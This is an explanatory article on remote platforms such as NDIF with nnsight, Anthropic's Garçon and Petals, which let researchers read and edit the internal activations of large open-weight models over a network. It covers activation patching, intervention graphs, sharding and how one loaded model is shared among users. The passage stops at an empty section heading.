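# Remote platforms for studying the internals of AI models without holding their weights

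## What remote access to model internals is and why it was built

A remote model-internals platform is a service that runs a large AI model on its own machines and lets people elsewhere read and change the model's internal computations over a network. The best documented is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project at Northeastern University in the United States. Its users write their experiments with a programming library called nnsight. A researcher with a laptop sends NDIF a description of an experiment, and NDIF's servers run it inside a model already loaded in memory and send back the numbers the researcher asked for.

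NDIF hosts open-weight models, which anyone, or anyone who accepts a licence, can download. Its users don't run their own copies because large models are expensive to run, not because the weights are secret. According to the launch announcement, Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024), researchers would work on models from companies such as Meta and Mistral AI. They would not get access to ChatGPT or Gemini, whose makers had not opened them to outside research. It is harder to say whether the same technique could work for a model with secret weights.

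### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. In a toy version with two inputs, 2 and 1, the first step multiplies 2 by 3 and 1 by −1, then adds the results to get 5. The second step multiplies 5 by 0.5, so the output is 2.5.

The numbers 3, −1 and 0.5 are the weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The 5 is an activation, an intermediate value that exists only while this input passes through. The gradient of the output with respect to that activation is 0.5, because raising the 5 by a small amount raises the output by half as much. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal value, made to see what the value causes, such as overwriting the 5 with a 0 in the middle of the run and seeing the output fall to 0.

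Large language models do the same with billions of weights and with nonlinear steps in between, so a gradient predicts only the effect of small changes. Their activations are vectors, long lists of numbers that one layer of artificial neurons passes to the next (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*).

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced both systems, describes an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The model normally continues "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". The experiment also runs the model on the same sentence with "Colosseum" in place of "Louvre". At one early layer, it copies the vector at the end of "Colosseum" and pastes it over the vector at the end of "Louvre". The model then continues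 the Louvre sentence with "Rome". Researchers call it activation patching when they copy an activation from one run into another and measure how the output changes. The result is evidence that the vector at that layer and position carries the information about the landmark that the model later uses to name a city.

An experiment that swaps a value halfway through a model's computation is impossible for someone who sees only the model's text. But the researcher does not need the weights on their own computer. A server in another state can run the model and let the researcher swap the value.

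### An interface, a download, or a platform

Most people use large models through commercial interfaces that give black-box access, meaning that users can only send text and receive text. *The Fabric*, NDIF's description of its own project, puts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this class because their users can neither observe nor alter any internal step. Secrecy is one reason for this design. David Bau, the computer scientist who leads NDIF, told Northeastern University that commercial operators also build their systems for efficient deployment, and that exposing the intermediate computation would interfere with this. Even an open model may sit behind a black-box interface. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that the standard programs for serving a model to many users, including vLLM, offered only black-box access. A university that used one of these programs to put an open model online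 would have done little to help its interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside.

Downloading the weights removes all such restrictions and gives full white-box access, because the owner of a copy can read, change or retrain any part of the model. But large models need a lot of hardware. At the usual precision each weight takes two bytes, so BLOOM, an open model of 176 billion weights from 2022, fills 352 GB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Petals* that this would take 44 consumer GPUs with 8 GB each. A single GPU can run the model if the weights are kept in ordinary memory and fed through it piece by piece, but BLOOM then needed at least 5.5 seconds per token (a word or part of one). That is tolerable for generating a sentence or two, but too slow for an experiment that repeats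 the run thousands of times.

For the largest models, money is not the only obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that a laboratory with top-end GPUs can comfortably work with models of up to about 70 billion weights. A model with 530 billion weights takes a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines, and the researcher must make the experiment work with sharding, the splitting of one model's weights across many processors. In the Louvre example, the vector to be copied might itself be split across processors. Arjun Guha, another of NDIF's lead investigators, said in Northeastern University's announcement that such experiments run a network in ways quite unlike commercial operation, so borrowing a company's serving set-up would not have been enough.

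A remote platform gives users white-box access to a model without giving them its weights. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes this as changing how a remote model runs "without taking custody" of it, and counts it as a form of structured access, in which outsiders can use a model in defined ways through an interface instead of receiving a copy. The operator loads the model once and many users share the expense, but they can use only the models the operator chooses and must follow its access rules. Anyone may install nnsight and use it on their own hardware, but NDIF reserves its publicly funded machines for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

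### How far behind the studied models were

To find out whether research had suffered because large models are hard to run, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed which models interpretability researchers had studied. They started with the 411 works cited in an earlier review of the field and excluded surveys, tutorials, software reports and anything without experiments on a model. They also excluded papers from before 2019 and papers that dealt only with closed models, custom-built models or models that did not use the transformer architecture, the design behind nearly all current language models. That left 184 papers. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects on which guessing earns about 25%.

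More capable open models had begun to appear by February 2023, but 60.6% of the surveyed papers published since then still studied models that scored below 40%. Only a few studied a model that scored 70% or more. The gap in size also widened, with the median openly downloadable model going from 2.7 times the size of the median studied model in 2019–2020 to 10.3 times in 2024.

Recording only the largest model in each paper makes these figures conservative, since many papers do most of their work on something smaller. Other features of the method bias the figures in the opposite direction or make them less precise. The 184 papers are those cited by a single review, not a random sample. The count leaves out research that companies did solely on their own closed models, so it describes only work on public models. A few models, mostly older ones of the BERT family, had no MMLU score on record,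 so the survey used the score of models of similar size. Two of the surveyed papers used Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B, which score well for their size, so researchers could close part of the MMLU gap without using a giant model.

The survey's larger weakness is that nobody asked the researchers why they had picked small models. Cost is a plausible reason, but small models are also quicker to search exhaustively, and researchers can check a new result on a well-studied model against older ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim only that the gap "may also be due to engineering and infrastructural barriers", which seems about right. The memory arithmetic is better evidence for the barrier than the survey is, but the survey adds that the field had in practice settled on models well below it.

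Whether this matters depends on how well findings about one model apply to others, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats as an open problem. "Mechanistic" here refers to the search for the specific internal steps that produce a behaviour. The paper cites some encouraging evidence from Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes, where certain mechanisms developed along similar lines during training regardless of size. If that held generally, researchers could study a small model in place of a large one, and the gap would matter little. But a small model can't be used to study an ability it lacks, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues base much of their case on abilities reported only in the largest models.

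All this describes the situation when NDIF was built. The project's researchers have not replaced the figures. Their 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, still relies on a 2024 survey of 184 papers and reports a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly analysed models and frontier systems. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues grew 3.7-fold, to 100 in 2025. The 2024 survey could not have included any of those 100 papers.

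More recent evidence covers only sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of many rarely active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers still validate these methods mainly on models of one or two billion weights before scaling up. For models above ten billion weights, the main open collections of sparse autoencoders are two sets that cover Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. This evidence gives no sign that everyday work has moved to the largest open models, though it does not repeat the earlier count.

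### From Garçon to NDIF

Researchers were studying models through a server before NDIF existed. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an early tool that Anthropic built so its own interpretability team could read and overwrite activations in the company's largest models. The team could fetch the weights from Anthropic's storage at any time, but it worked through a server because the largest models no longer fitted on one computer and the usual notebook methods broke down for them. The team then found the server useful for smaller models too, since keeping a popular model loaded meant that researchers didn't have to wait at the start of an experiment. By December 2021 the team was using Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work, but nobody outside the company could use it.

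Borzunov and colleagues introduced Petals in September 2022 for people without a cluster. Volunteers each host a few layers of a model on their own GPUs, and a user's data passes from one volunteer to the next. Petals ran BLOOM at about one step per second, several times faster than the single-GPU method. Unlike most public interfaces, it also let users see the activations between layers.

NDIF provided the same kind of access on publicly funded machines. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern in spring 2024. NSF said the project was meant to overcome the difficulty posed by the size of modern language models, which often have more than 100 billion parameters, and would run on DeltaAI, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to the federal record as copied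 in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF is providing the money in stages, and had formally committed about $1.6 million at the start and $6.19 million by August 2025.

In a July 2024 memo, Bau wrote that the first goal was to let academics experiment on open models with more than about 100 billion weights, which they were free to download but mostly could not run. Safety audits, and services that might one day include closed models, would come later. Early testers tried the system on Llama 3.1 405B, then the most capable open-weight model. The paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

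The NDIF software is free to copy, so others can build their own platforms. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which 16 researchers from seven countries used between 12 May and 25 June 2025. Europe has large public supercomputers, but they are not set up for interactive work on a model that is already running, and smaller research groups often struggle to get time on them.

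NDIF began with a fixed set of models. In September 2025 it invited applications for a pilot in which users could ask for other models to be loaded, including checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save partway through training (NDIF, 2025). By April 2026 NDIF offered loading on demand as a regular feature, according to its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The models shown there ranged from GPT-J, with about six billion weights, to Llama 3.1 405B, and included an image generator. The public can download the weights of all these models.

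## How a researcher writes an experiment for a model held elsewhere

nnsight works on models written in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. A PyTorch model is a tree of named parts called modules. Each module takes in tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and produces new ones. A transformer layer is a module, and so are the smaller pieces inside it.

Researchers ordinarily change an activation in such a model with a hook, a function that they attach to a module and that PyTorch calls each time the module runs. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a hook in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B sets three chosen neurons to 10. The model's continuation of the prompt "The truth is the" then reverses its meaning, for instance with "lie" in place of "truth".

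A hook has to run in the same process as the model. This is easy on a researcher's own machine, and tools such as TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit work this way. On a shared server, it would mean letting strangers run their own code in the model's process. Anthropic's Garçon let its users do this, but each user then needed a separate loaded copy of the model.

NDIF's designers wanted researchers to be able to describe an experiment without accessing the model, save the description to a file and send it. nnsight produces this description from code that looks much like ordinary PyTorch. The experiment with "truth" and "lie" takes six lines with a hook and three with nnsight.

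### A model with no weights in it

An experiment begins with a line such as `lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")`. nnsight then downloads the model's configuration and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from Hugging Face, a website that distributes open models. It uses the configuration to build what its developers call a meta model, which has all the real model's modules under the same names, but with placeholders instead of weights. Each placeholder records only a tensor's shape and data type. In a remote experiment, the researcher's computer doesn't download the real weights, which would fill about 16 GB.

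The researcher can write an experiment using only the placeholders. nnsight wraps every module in an object with an `.input` and an `.output`, so `lm.model.layers[5].output` refers to the activations that leave layer 5 (the sixth layer, since numbering starts at zero), even before they exist. The researcher can print the model to see its modules and their names.

The same code can also run locally. According to NNsight's introduction for new users, the argument `dispatch=True` loads the real weights in version 0.8.4 of the library. A researcher can get an experiment working with GPT-2 on a laptop, then switch to a larger model, supply an NDIF key and add `remote=True` to run it remotely. The code usually needs some editing, because module names differ between model families. For example, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`.

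### Recording operations instead of running them

The experiment goes inside a tracing context, an indented block of Python that starts with a line such as `with lm.trace(prompt):`. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the code in this block computes nothing when Python first goes through it. If the researcher writes `lm.model.layers[5].output`, nnsight returns a stand-in called a proxy. Multiplying the proxy by two records an instruction to double the output of layer 5 and returns another proxy for the result. nnsight does this by replacing Python's basic operations, such as indexing and assignment, and 217 basic PyTorch tensor operations with versions that record each operation.

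Nothing runs until the block ends and the record is complete. In a local experiment, nnsight then attaches temporary hooks to the modules the researcher mentioned, runs the model and removes the hooks. In a remote experiment, it converts the record to JSON, a text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF, where the server runs the recorded operations between the model's own steps.

Most intermediate values never leave the server. nnsight deletes each result as soon as no later operation needs it, which frees memory. To keep a value, the researcher calls `.save()` on it. This adds an operation that depends on the value and never releases it, so the value stays in memory until the run ends and is then sent to the researcher's computer. After the block, the saved variable holds actual numbers, which the researcher can plot or analyse. A researcher who forgets to save a value has to run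 the experiment again to get it.

Gradients work in a similar way. Inside the block, the researcher defines the quantity of interest, asks for `.grad` on some activation and calls `.backward()`, the PyTorch command that computes gradients from the output back towards the input. nnsight captures the gradient when the backward pass reaches that activation. The researcher can also overwrite the gradient. One of the paper's samples sets it to zero at one layer and doubles it at another.

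*NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post by one of the developers on a PyTorch developers' forum, compares the library with Penzai, Google DeepMind's toolkit for JAX, another Python library for neural networks. The team considered an interface like Penzai's but chose Python contexts because they thought contexts were easier to use and kept complicated changes readable as ordinary PyTorch code. The drawback of a recording design is that the code looks as if it runs immediately, but a researcher who prints a value inside the block sees a description of a proxy, not an activation.

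### The intervention graph and its validity rule

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the recorded experiment an intervention graph. They define it starting from the model's own computation graph, C = (V, A, E). V is a set of variable nodes, which are values such as tensors. A is a set of apply nodes, which are operations, and in nnsight each apply node corresponds to a PyTorch module. E ⊆ (V × A) ∪ (A × V) is a set of arrows, which run from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. A value can go into many operations. An operation can take in many values but produces only one, which may be a bundle of several tensors. The graph has no cycles, so no value depends on itself.

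The toy network described earlier makes a short graph:

v₁ → a₁ → v₂ → a₂ → v₃

Here v₁ is the pair of inputs, a₁ is the weighted sum, v₂ is the activation 5, a₂ is the multiplication by 0.5, and v₃ is the output, 2.5.

A researcher's edit is another small graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), together with two sets of arrows that connect it to the model:

- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the researcher's operations.
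- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry the researcher's values into the model's operations.

To double the activation in the toy network, a getter passes v₂, which is 5, to a new operation, a′₁, which multiplies it by two. A setter then passes the result, v′₁ = 10, to a₂ in place of v₂, which changes the network's output from 2.5 to 5. An experiment can include many such edits, and the intervention graph is the union of them all. Joining this graph to the model's graph is called interleaving.

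To keep the combined graph free of cycles, the paper requires that for every getter (vᵢ, a′ⱼ) and every setter (v′ₖ, aₗ), no path leads from aₗ to vᵢ or from v′ₖ to a′ⱼ. This rules out, for example, reading the toy network's output v₃, doubling it and feeding the result into a₂. Since a₂ is the operation that produces v₃, the output would have to exist before the network could compute it.

In a language model, the rule means that a value from layer 20 cannot change layer 5's output in the same pass, because layer 5 has already finished. A researcher who wants to put a late activation into an early layer needs two passes, one to get the value and another to insert it.

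As published, the condition is slightly stricter than it needs to be. An experiment might add a fixed vector at layer 5, then compare the activation at layer 20 with that vector to measure how much of it remains. The edit and the comparison use the same vector, so they belong to one connected piece of the intervention graph. That piece writes to layer 5 and reads from layer 20, and a path runs from the first to the second, so the condition would exclude the experiment. But the experiment contains no cycle, because the added vector doesn't depend on anything at layer 20. An experiment can be run if it has no cycles, so for a single edit the stated condition is sufficient but not necessary.

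The rule also applies only to values. A later module is available from the start, so a researcher can apply it early. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers pass the vector from a middle layer straight through the model's final module, which normally turns the last layer's vector into a prediction of the next token. This gives the token that the model would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. Applying a late module to an early value adds a branch to the graph but creates no cycle. NNsight includes the technique among its introductory examples.

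### The Louvre experiment line by line

The activation-patching experiment with the Colosseum and the Louvre needs only a few lines. This is a condensed version of the paper's code, with the argument that sends it to NDIF added:

```python
prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]

with lm.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    h = lm.model.layers[5].output[0]
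    h[1, 6, :] = h[0, 5, :]
    result = lm.output.save()

best = result["logits"][1, -1].argmax()
print(lm.tokenizer.decode(best))
```

The model processes both sentences as one batch, with the Colosseum sentence in row 0 and the Louvre sentence in row 1. The variable `h` holds layer 5's output for both sentences. Its three indices are the row, the token's position in the sentence, and the place within that token's vector.

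The next line does the patching. Its right-hand side is the whole vector at position 5 of the Colosseum sentence, the last token of "Colosseum", and its left-hand side is the vector at position 6 of the Louvre sentence, the last token of "Louvre". The assignment copies the first vector over the second and leaves the rest of the Louvre sentence as it was. The researcher has to find these positions by checking how the tokenizer splits each sentence, counting any padding tokens it adds to make the sentences equally long.

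The model continues from layer 6 onwards with the changed vector. Its final output contains a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary at every position. The last two lines run on the researcher's own computer. They find the highest score at the end of the Louvre sentence and turn its token back into text, which gives "Rome" instead of "Paris".

In the intervention graph, getters carry layer 5's output to two operations. One extracts the Colosseum vector, and the other writes that vector into the Louvre row. A setter then passes the edited tensor to layer 6. The edit is valid because no path leads from layer 6 back to layer 5's output. Both sentences run in one batch, so layer 5 produces the two vectors together and the experiment needs only one pass.

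The code above returns the scores for both sentences at every position, but the researcher uses only one set. If the code picked the highest score inside the tracing block, it would return only a single token number. Version 0.8.4 also lets the researcher give each sentence its own sub-block, called an invoke, in which only that sentence's activations are visible. The researcher then doesn't have to keep track of row numbers when each sentence needs separate treatment.

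Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present the experiment as a code sample. It uses one pair of sentences and one layer, which is too little to show where the model handles a landmark's identity. To find that out, a researcher would repeat the patch at every layer and at several positions, with many pairs of landmarks. This would take hundreds or thousands of passes.

### Several passes in one request

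A researcher can group several passes in an nnsight session, which is an outer block that contains several tracing blocks. Nothing runs until the outer block ends, and then the whole set goes to the server as a single request and runs in order. This saves waiting time and lets a later pass use a value from an earlier one without the value leaving the server. For example, the first pass can get an activation from layer 20 and the second can insert it at layer 5.

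Training needs sessions more than patching does, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The paper's sample code trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. It attaches the adapter to part of the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B and trains the model to answer "Paris" to an essentially empty prompt. The training data are 100 copies of that example in batches of ten, so the code runs ten passes. After each pass, it compares the model's prediction with "Paris", computes gradients and adjusts the adapter.

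If each update were a separate request, the researcher would have to download the adapter after every update and upload it again for the next. In a session, the server creates the adapter's weights, updates them ten times and returns them at the end. The researcher can then use them locally, or send them back with a later experiment. The paper includes the code but no measurement of how well the trained adapter works, so the sample is evidence only of what nnsight can express.

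### Checking shapes before sending

A small mistake can make a long session fail halfway, and many mistakes in the code for these experiments are mismatches of shape. For example, GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers each, so a researcher can't paste in a vector of 1,000 numbers. This error can be detected without running the model.

nnsight can find such errors on the researcher's own computer with PyTorch's fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no contents. The user can ask for a scan, in which nnsight passes fake tensors through the meta model and notes the shape that each module takes in and puts out. With validation switched on as well, nnsight tries each of the researcher's operations on the fake tensors as it records them, and reports an error if the shapes don't fit.

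These checks cannot show whether the experiment is the one the researcher intended. In the Louvre example, copying from position 4 instead of position 5 would pass every test, because all the vectors in a layer have the same length. The code would run and print a city, but the researcher would misinterpret the result.

A more awkward problem is that what a module returns can differ. The paper's code uses `output[0]` because the Llama layer returned several things, with the activations first. In version 0.8.4, a GPT-2 layer returns the activations directly, so `output[0]` selects the first sentence in the batch. Some old code will fail with an error. But code such as `output[0][:, -1]`, which a researcher might write to get the vector at the last token of every sentence, would run without an error and return the last number of each vector in the first sentence. A careful user would notice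 the difference in a scan, which shows the shape of the layer's output, but users don't have to check it.

### From a recorded graph to Python code

The library has since changed how it handles the code in a tracing block. According to NNsight's developer guide, Python now leaves the block as soon as it enters, before running any line in it. The library extracts the block's source code, parses and compiles it, and then executes it in a separate thread, which can run alongside the model.

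In the Louvre experiment, the model starts processing the two sentences while the researcher's code starts in its own thread. The code pauses at the line that reads the output of layer 5 until the model has computed it. The code then receives the real tensor, copies the Colosseum vector into the Louvre row and pauses again at the line that reads the final output. The model continues from layer 6 with the edited tensor. Once it has produced its scores, the code saves them and ends.

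The researcher writes almost the same lines as before, but the variables now hold real tensors when those lines run. This matters most for code that makes decisions, such as zeroing an activation only if it is larger than some threshold. While nnsight was recording operations, the activation had no value, so an ordinary Python `if` could not have worked on it, and the library needed substitutes for normal Python. For example, the paper's training samples import nnsight's own version of Python's `list`, report values with its `log` function, and in one case loop over the data through a method of the session. The examples for version 0.8.4 use an ordinary `for` loop to collect the model's generated tokens in a list.

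Getting rid of these substitutes is probably much of the reason for the change, but NNsight now tells users to write their operations in the order in which they happen. Previously, the library recorded the operations in a graph and sorted them by module, so users could read layer 20 on one line and layer 5 on the next. Now the code runs in a thread that pauses for each value, so it waits until layer 20 has finished, and by then it is too late to read layer 5. The rule against cycles still holds, since it comes from the order of the model's computation rather than from the software, but some experiments that satisfy it will now fail if their lines are in the wrong order.

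NNsight advises users to state how many tokens a loop over generated text should cover, because otherwise the code after the loop may not run. The code is probably skipped because an open-ended loop keeps waiting for another token after the model has stopped producing them.

Version 0.8.4 also gives researchers more access to the model than the paper's design does. The paper's formal definition treats each operation of the model as a whole module, so an experiment can read and change a module's inputs and outputs. The `.source` feature now gives access to individual steps inside a module's code. Other additions let a researcher skip a module or make an edit that stays in place for later runs.

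nnsight no longer records the block as a list of operations, which implies that a request to NDIF has to carry the researcher's code and any local values it uses. A recorded graph was in some ways neater, because it could contain only operations that nnsight had wrapped, and a researcher could store it as text and compare versions. Python code can contain almost anything, so a server that accepts it has more to guard against. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had given arbitrary code as the reason Garçon's users could not safely share one loaded model.

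## How one loaded model serves many researchers

At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB of GPU memory. Ten research groups would need more than eight terabytes to load a private copy each, but only 810 GB plus working space for their experiments if they shared one. Sharing only works if the servers can run many different experiments on a model that occupies many GPUs, and if no experiment changes the model for later users.

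### From the laptop to the GPUs and back

Suppose a researcher sends the Louvre experiment to a large model on NDIF. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, nnsight sends the request to a front end, a web server that runs no models. The New England Research Cloud hosts this server, while most of the GPUs belong to DeltaAI in Illinois. The front end uses Ray, an open-source system for distributing work over many machines, to store and queue the request. A routing service then checks which model the request is for and passes it to the machines that hold that model.

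Each model has its own set of GPUs, and NDIF runs a separate process for each shard of a large model. The request goes first to shard 0, the head shard, which sends the whole experiment to the others, even though each shard holds only a slice of the weights. No shard starts until all of them have it.

After the run, the head shard collects the values the researcher chose to save and uploads them to a second data store, at the front end. It also notifies the researcher's computer over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the server can send a message at any time. nnsight then downloads the results and puts them into the saved variables. All this happens between the end of the tracing block and the next line of the researcher's code.

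Heithoff and colleagues built the European pilot from the same kinds of parts. Their front end used FastAPI, a Python web framework. Ray ran the waiting requests in order of arrival, and MinIO stored the data.

### Whole tensors from a split model

Sharding creates a problem for the researcher's code. NDIF divides large models by tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds part of the weights of every layer and computes part of that layer's result. Suppose a layer produces a vector of eight numbers on four GPUs, with two numbers on each, and a researcher wants to set the largest of the eight to zero. Finding the largest requires comparing numbers from all four GPUs, but the researcher wrote the code as if the whole vector were in one place.

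When an experiment reaches a tensor like this, NDIF records which piece is on which GPU. It then gathers the pieces, so that every GPU briefly holds all eight numbers, and runs the researcher's operations on the complete vector. It uses the record to divide the edited vector again, and each GPU continues with its own two numbers.

nnsight does much the same when it works with the serving program vLLM. According to the developer guide that NDIF publishes for the library, the GPUs gather all the pieces, run identical copies of the researcher's code and split the result. This repeats a small calculation on every GPU, but each one then already has the edited vector and only needs to keep its own slice. Otherwise one GPU would have to do the work and send the result to the rest.

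The researcher can therefore use the same code whether the model runs on one GPU or sixteen. This requires extra communication and memory inside the cluster, and the amount grows with the number of places in the model that an experiment reads or edits. If an experiment edits every layer, the GPUs have to exchange data at every layer.

NDIF also loads the weights without assembling the whole model in one place. It starts with a model made of placeholders, like the one nnsight builds on the researcher's computer. As it reads the weights, it converts each module into its divided form and caps how much undivided data can be in memory at once.

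Heithoff and colleagues report occasional crashes when a model was sharded across several GPUs, and they attribute these crashes to access to shared parameters such as weights and biases.

### Taking turns, and plans to share a pass

Co-tenancy means that several users share one loaded copy of a model, either at the same time or by taking turns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which arrangement NDIF has. The main text of their paper describes concurrent sharing, but the appendix on system design describes "sequential co-tenancy" and leaves parallel sharing to future versions.

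The two descriptions are compatible if "concurrently" refers to the service as a whole. Requests for different models can run at the same time, because each model has its own GPUs. But NDIF kept a single shared instance of each model, so two requests for the same model had to run one after the other. The second user still saved the time and memory needed to load another copy.

Turn-taking wastes some of the GPUs' capacity, because a GPU can process many sentences together in little more time than it needs for one. When Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on eight data-centre GPUs, generating text for 32 inputs at once produced about 24 times as many tokens per second as generating it for one. An experiment with two short sentences, like the Louvre example, leaves most of the capacity unused.

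The planned alternative would put several users' sentences into the same pass. Suppose one user sends the two sentences of the Louvre experiment and another sends three sentences. The server could combine them into a batch of five rows and record that rows 0 and 1 belong to the first user and rows 2 to 4 to the second. The second user's code would have access only to activations from rows 2 to 4, which it would index as rows 0 to 2. Gradients would have to pass through this slicing correctly, which the appendix lists as a requirement. nnsight already does something similar within a single request when a researcher puts each sentence in a separate invoke.

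The library now implements part of this plan. In the vLLM integration, each prompt goes to the engine with the user's experiment attached. The component that runs the model on the GPUs tracks which part of the batch belongs to which experiment. It runs the experiments' code during the forward pass, when the model produces its scores, and when it chooses the next token. It also handles continuous batching, in which vLLM adds new requests to a batch as others finish.

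That is evidence of what nnsight can do with vLLM, which people can also run on their own machines, but it doesn't establish that NDIF's public service combines requests from unrelated users. According to the published account, the service runs requests in turn, and the European pilot also ran them in order of arrival. That account may be out of date, since NDIF's developers were still changing the server's code in January 2026, according to their repository listing, *National Deep Inference Fabric*. Sequential sharing is the safer description of NDIF until its operators document something else.

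Neither arrangement lets different models share a GPU. In the European pilot, which had eight 48 GB GPUs, GPT-2 small took one GPU, a model with 8 billion weights took two, and one with 70.6 billion took five. GPT-2 small's 124 million weights, at two bytes each, fill only about a quarter of a gigabyte, but no other model could use the rest of that GPU's memory. Heithoff and colleagues had chosen high-memory GPUs partly because they hoped to put several models on each, and they name the unused memory as one of the pilot's main inefficiencies.

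### What keeps one experiment out of another

Most interventions don't have to be undone, because an activation exists only during one pass through the model. If a researcher overwrites the vector for "Louvre" with the vector for "Colosseum", the change disappears when the pass ends, and the next user's prompt produces new activations from the same weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues rely mainly on this to keep one user's experiment from affecting another's. Each experiment adds operations to one run of the model and leaves the original computation intact.

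Weights persist from one request to the next, so if a user could set one to zero in the shared model, everyone afterwards would be studying a damaged model, perhaps without noticing. To prevent this, NDIF gives users "a copy of the parameters" instead of direct access to the originals. Presumably it copies only the weights that an experiment accesses, since copying all of Llama 3.1 405B would take another 810 GB per user and defeat the purpose of sharing.

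If several users shared a pass, each would have their own rows in the batch. A transformer processes each row independently, so an edit to one row doesn't affect the others, apart from small rounding differences. But every row goes through the same weights, so changing a weight would affect all of them. To modify a layer, users would instead have to add something to its output in their own rows. The LoRA adapter in the paper's training example works this way, so two users could in principle train different adapters on the same model in the same pass.

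This keeps users' data separate, but they still share a machine. A request that fills the GPUs' memory or crashes the model's process can delay other users, even if it never touches their data. A shared pass would make this worse, because one failure could stop several experiments at once.

### Three places to run the researcher's code

NDIF's published design runs the researcher's operations on the server but accepts them only as a JSON file, which contains data and not a program. The server reads the names of the operations and carries out only those it recognises, so a request can't open a file or inspect another user's results unless the server has an operation for doing so.

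Running only operations on an approved list isolates users well and keeps the cost per user low, because they can share a loaded model, but it limits the experiments they can write. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim that nnsight can express any experiment that a researcher could write with ordinary PyTorch hooks. That is plausible for arithmetic on tensors, which covers most interpretability work. But a hook can contain any Python code, including calls to unrelated libraries, and an approved list can't cover all of that.

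Anthropic's Garçon also ran the researcher's code on the server, but it accepted any Python. It defined named points inside each model. A researcher wrote a function for one of these points, and Garçon called the function with the tensor there. The function could store data for later or return a changed tensor for the model to continue with. Garçon sent these functions to the server using cloudpickle, a tool that packages Python code so that another machine can run it.

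Elhage and colleagues used this freedom to find the tokens that most strongly activated each neuron. They could run millions of texts through a model while a function on the server kept a running list of each neuron's ten highest activations. Sending every activation back to the researcher would have been slower by orders of magnitude. When a model ran on several GPUs, one Garçon process received each request and broadcast it to the others, all of them ran it in step, and the first process gathered any data to send back. NDIF later used a similar arrangement. Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems.

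The two teams disagree about whether Garçon's users could share a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that each user needed a private instance, but Elhage and colleagues write that Garçon stored recorded values separately for each connection so that several users could share a server. Sharing was evidently possible, and a private instance was a precaution. Garçon kept users' recordings separate, but a user's function could run any Python code, so it could have changed the weights or read a colleague's data. Employees of one company can accept that risk, but a public service that allowed the same freedom would need a separate copy of the model for each user or some other strong barrier between them.

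Even at Anthropic, private instances tied up GPUs. Researchers could start a server from a notebook, and by default it shut down after an hour without use to free GPUs from forgotten experiments.

In Petals, user code runs only on the user's own computer, called the client. The client finds a chain of volunteers' machines whose blocks of layers cover the whole model. It turns the prompt into vectors, sends these through the chain and converts the final vectors into a prediction. To edit the vectors between two blocks, the client takes them back after the first block, changes them with any code the researcher chooses and sends them on to the second.

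Training follows the same division. The volunteers' computers pass gradients back through their layers but never update the weights. Any new weights, such as those of an adapter, stay on the client. Many people can therefore train different things on the same layers at once without interfering. This is a simpler guarantee than NDIF's, because a client sends only numbers to process.

Petals lets researchers use any code or library, but only on values that leave a volunteer's machine. To change a step inside a layer, they have to host that layer themselves, which is possible because the weights are public. They also have to trust the volunteers, who receive their vectors and could return wrong ones.

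Petals reduces the number of GPUs a researcher needs but adds network traffic, because every edit in the middle of the model sends activations to the client and back. To reduce the traffic, Petals compresses the vectors passed between machines. It also stores the weights at about one byte each instead of two, which halves the number of machines BLOOM needs from 44 to 22. Borzunov and colleagues found that the smaller weights barely changed BLOOM's average score on three language tests, which went from 70.1 to 70.3. But the activations are no longer exactly those of the original model, which may matter to an interpretability researcher who studies them individually.

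### After requests began to carry Python

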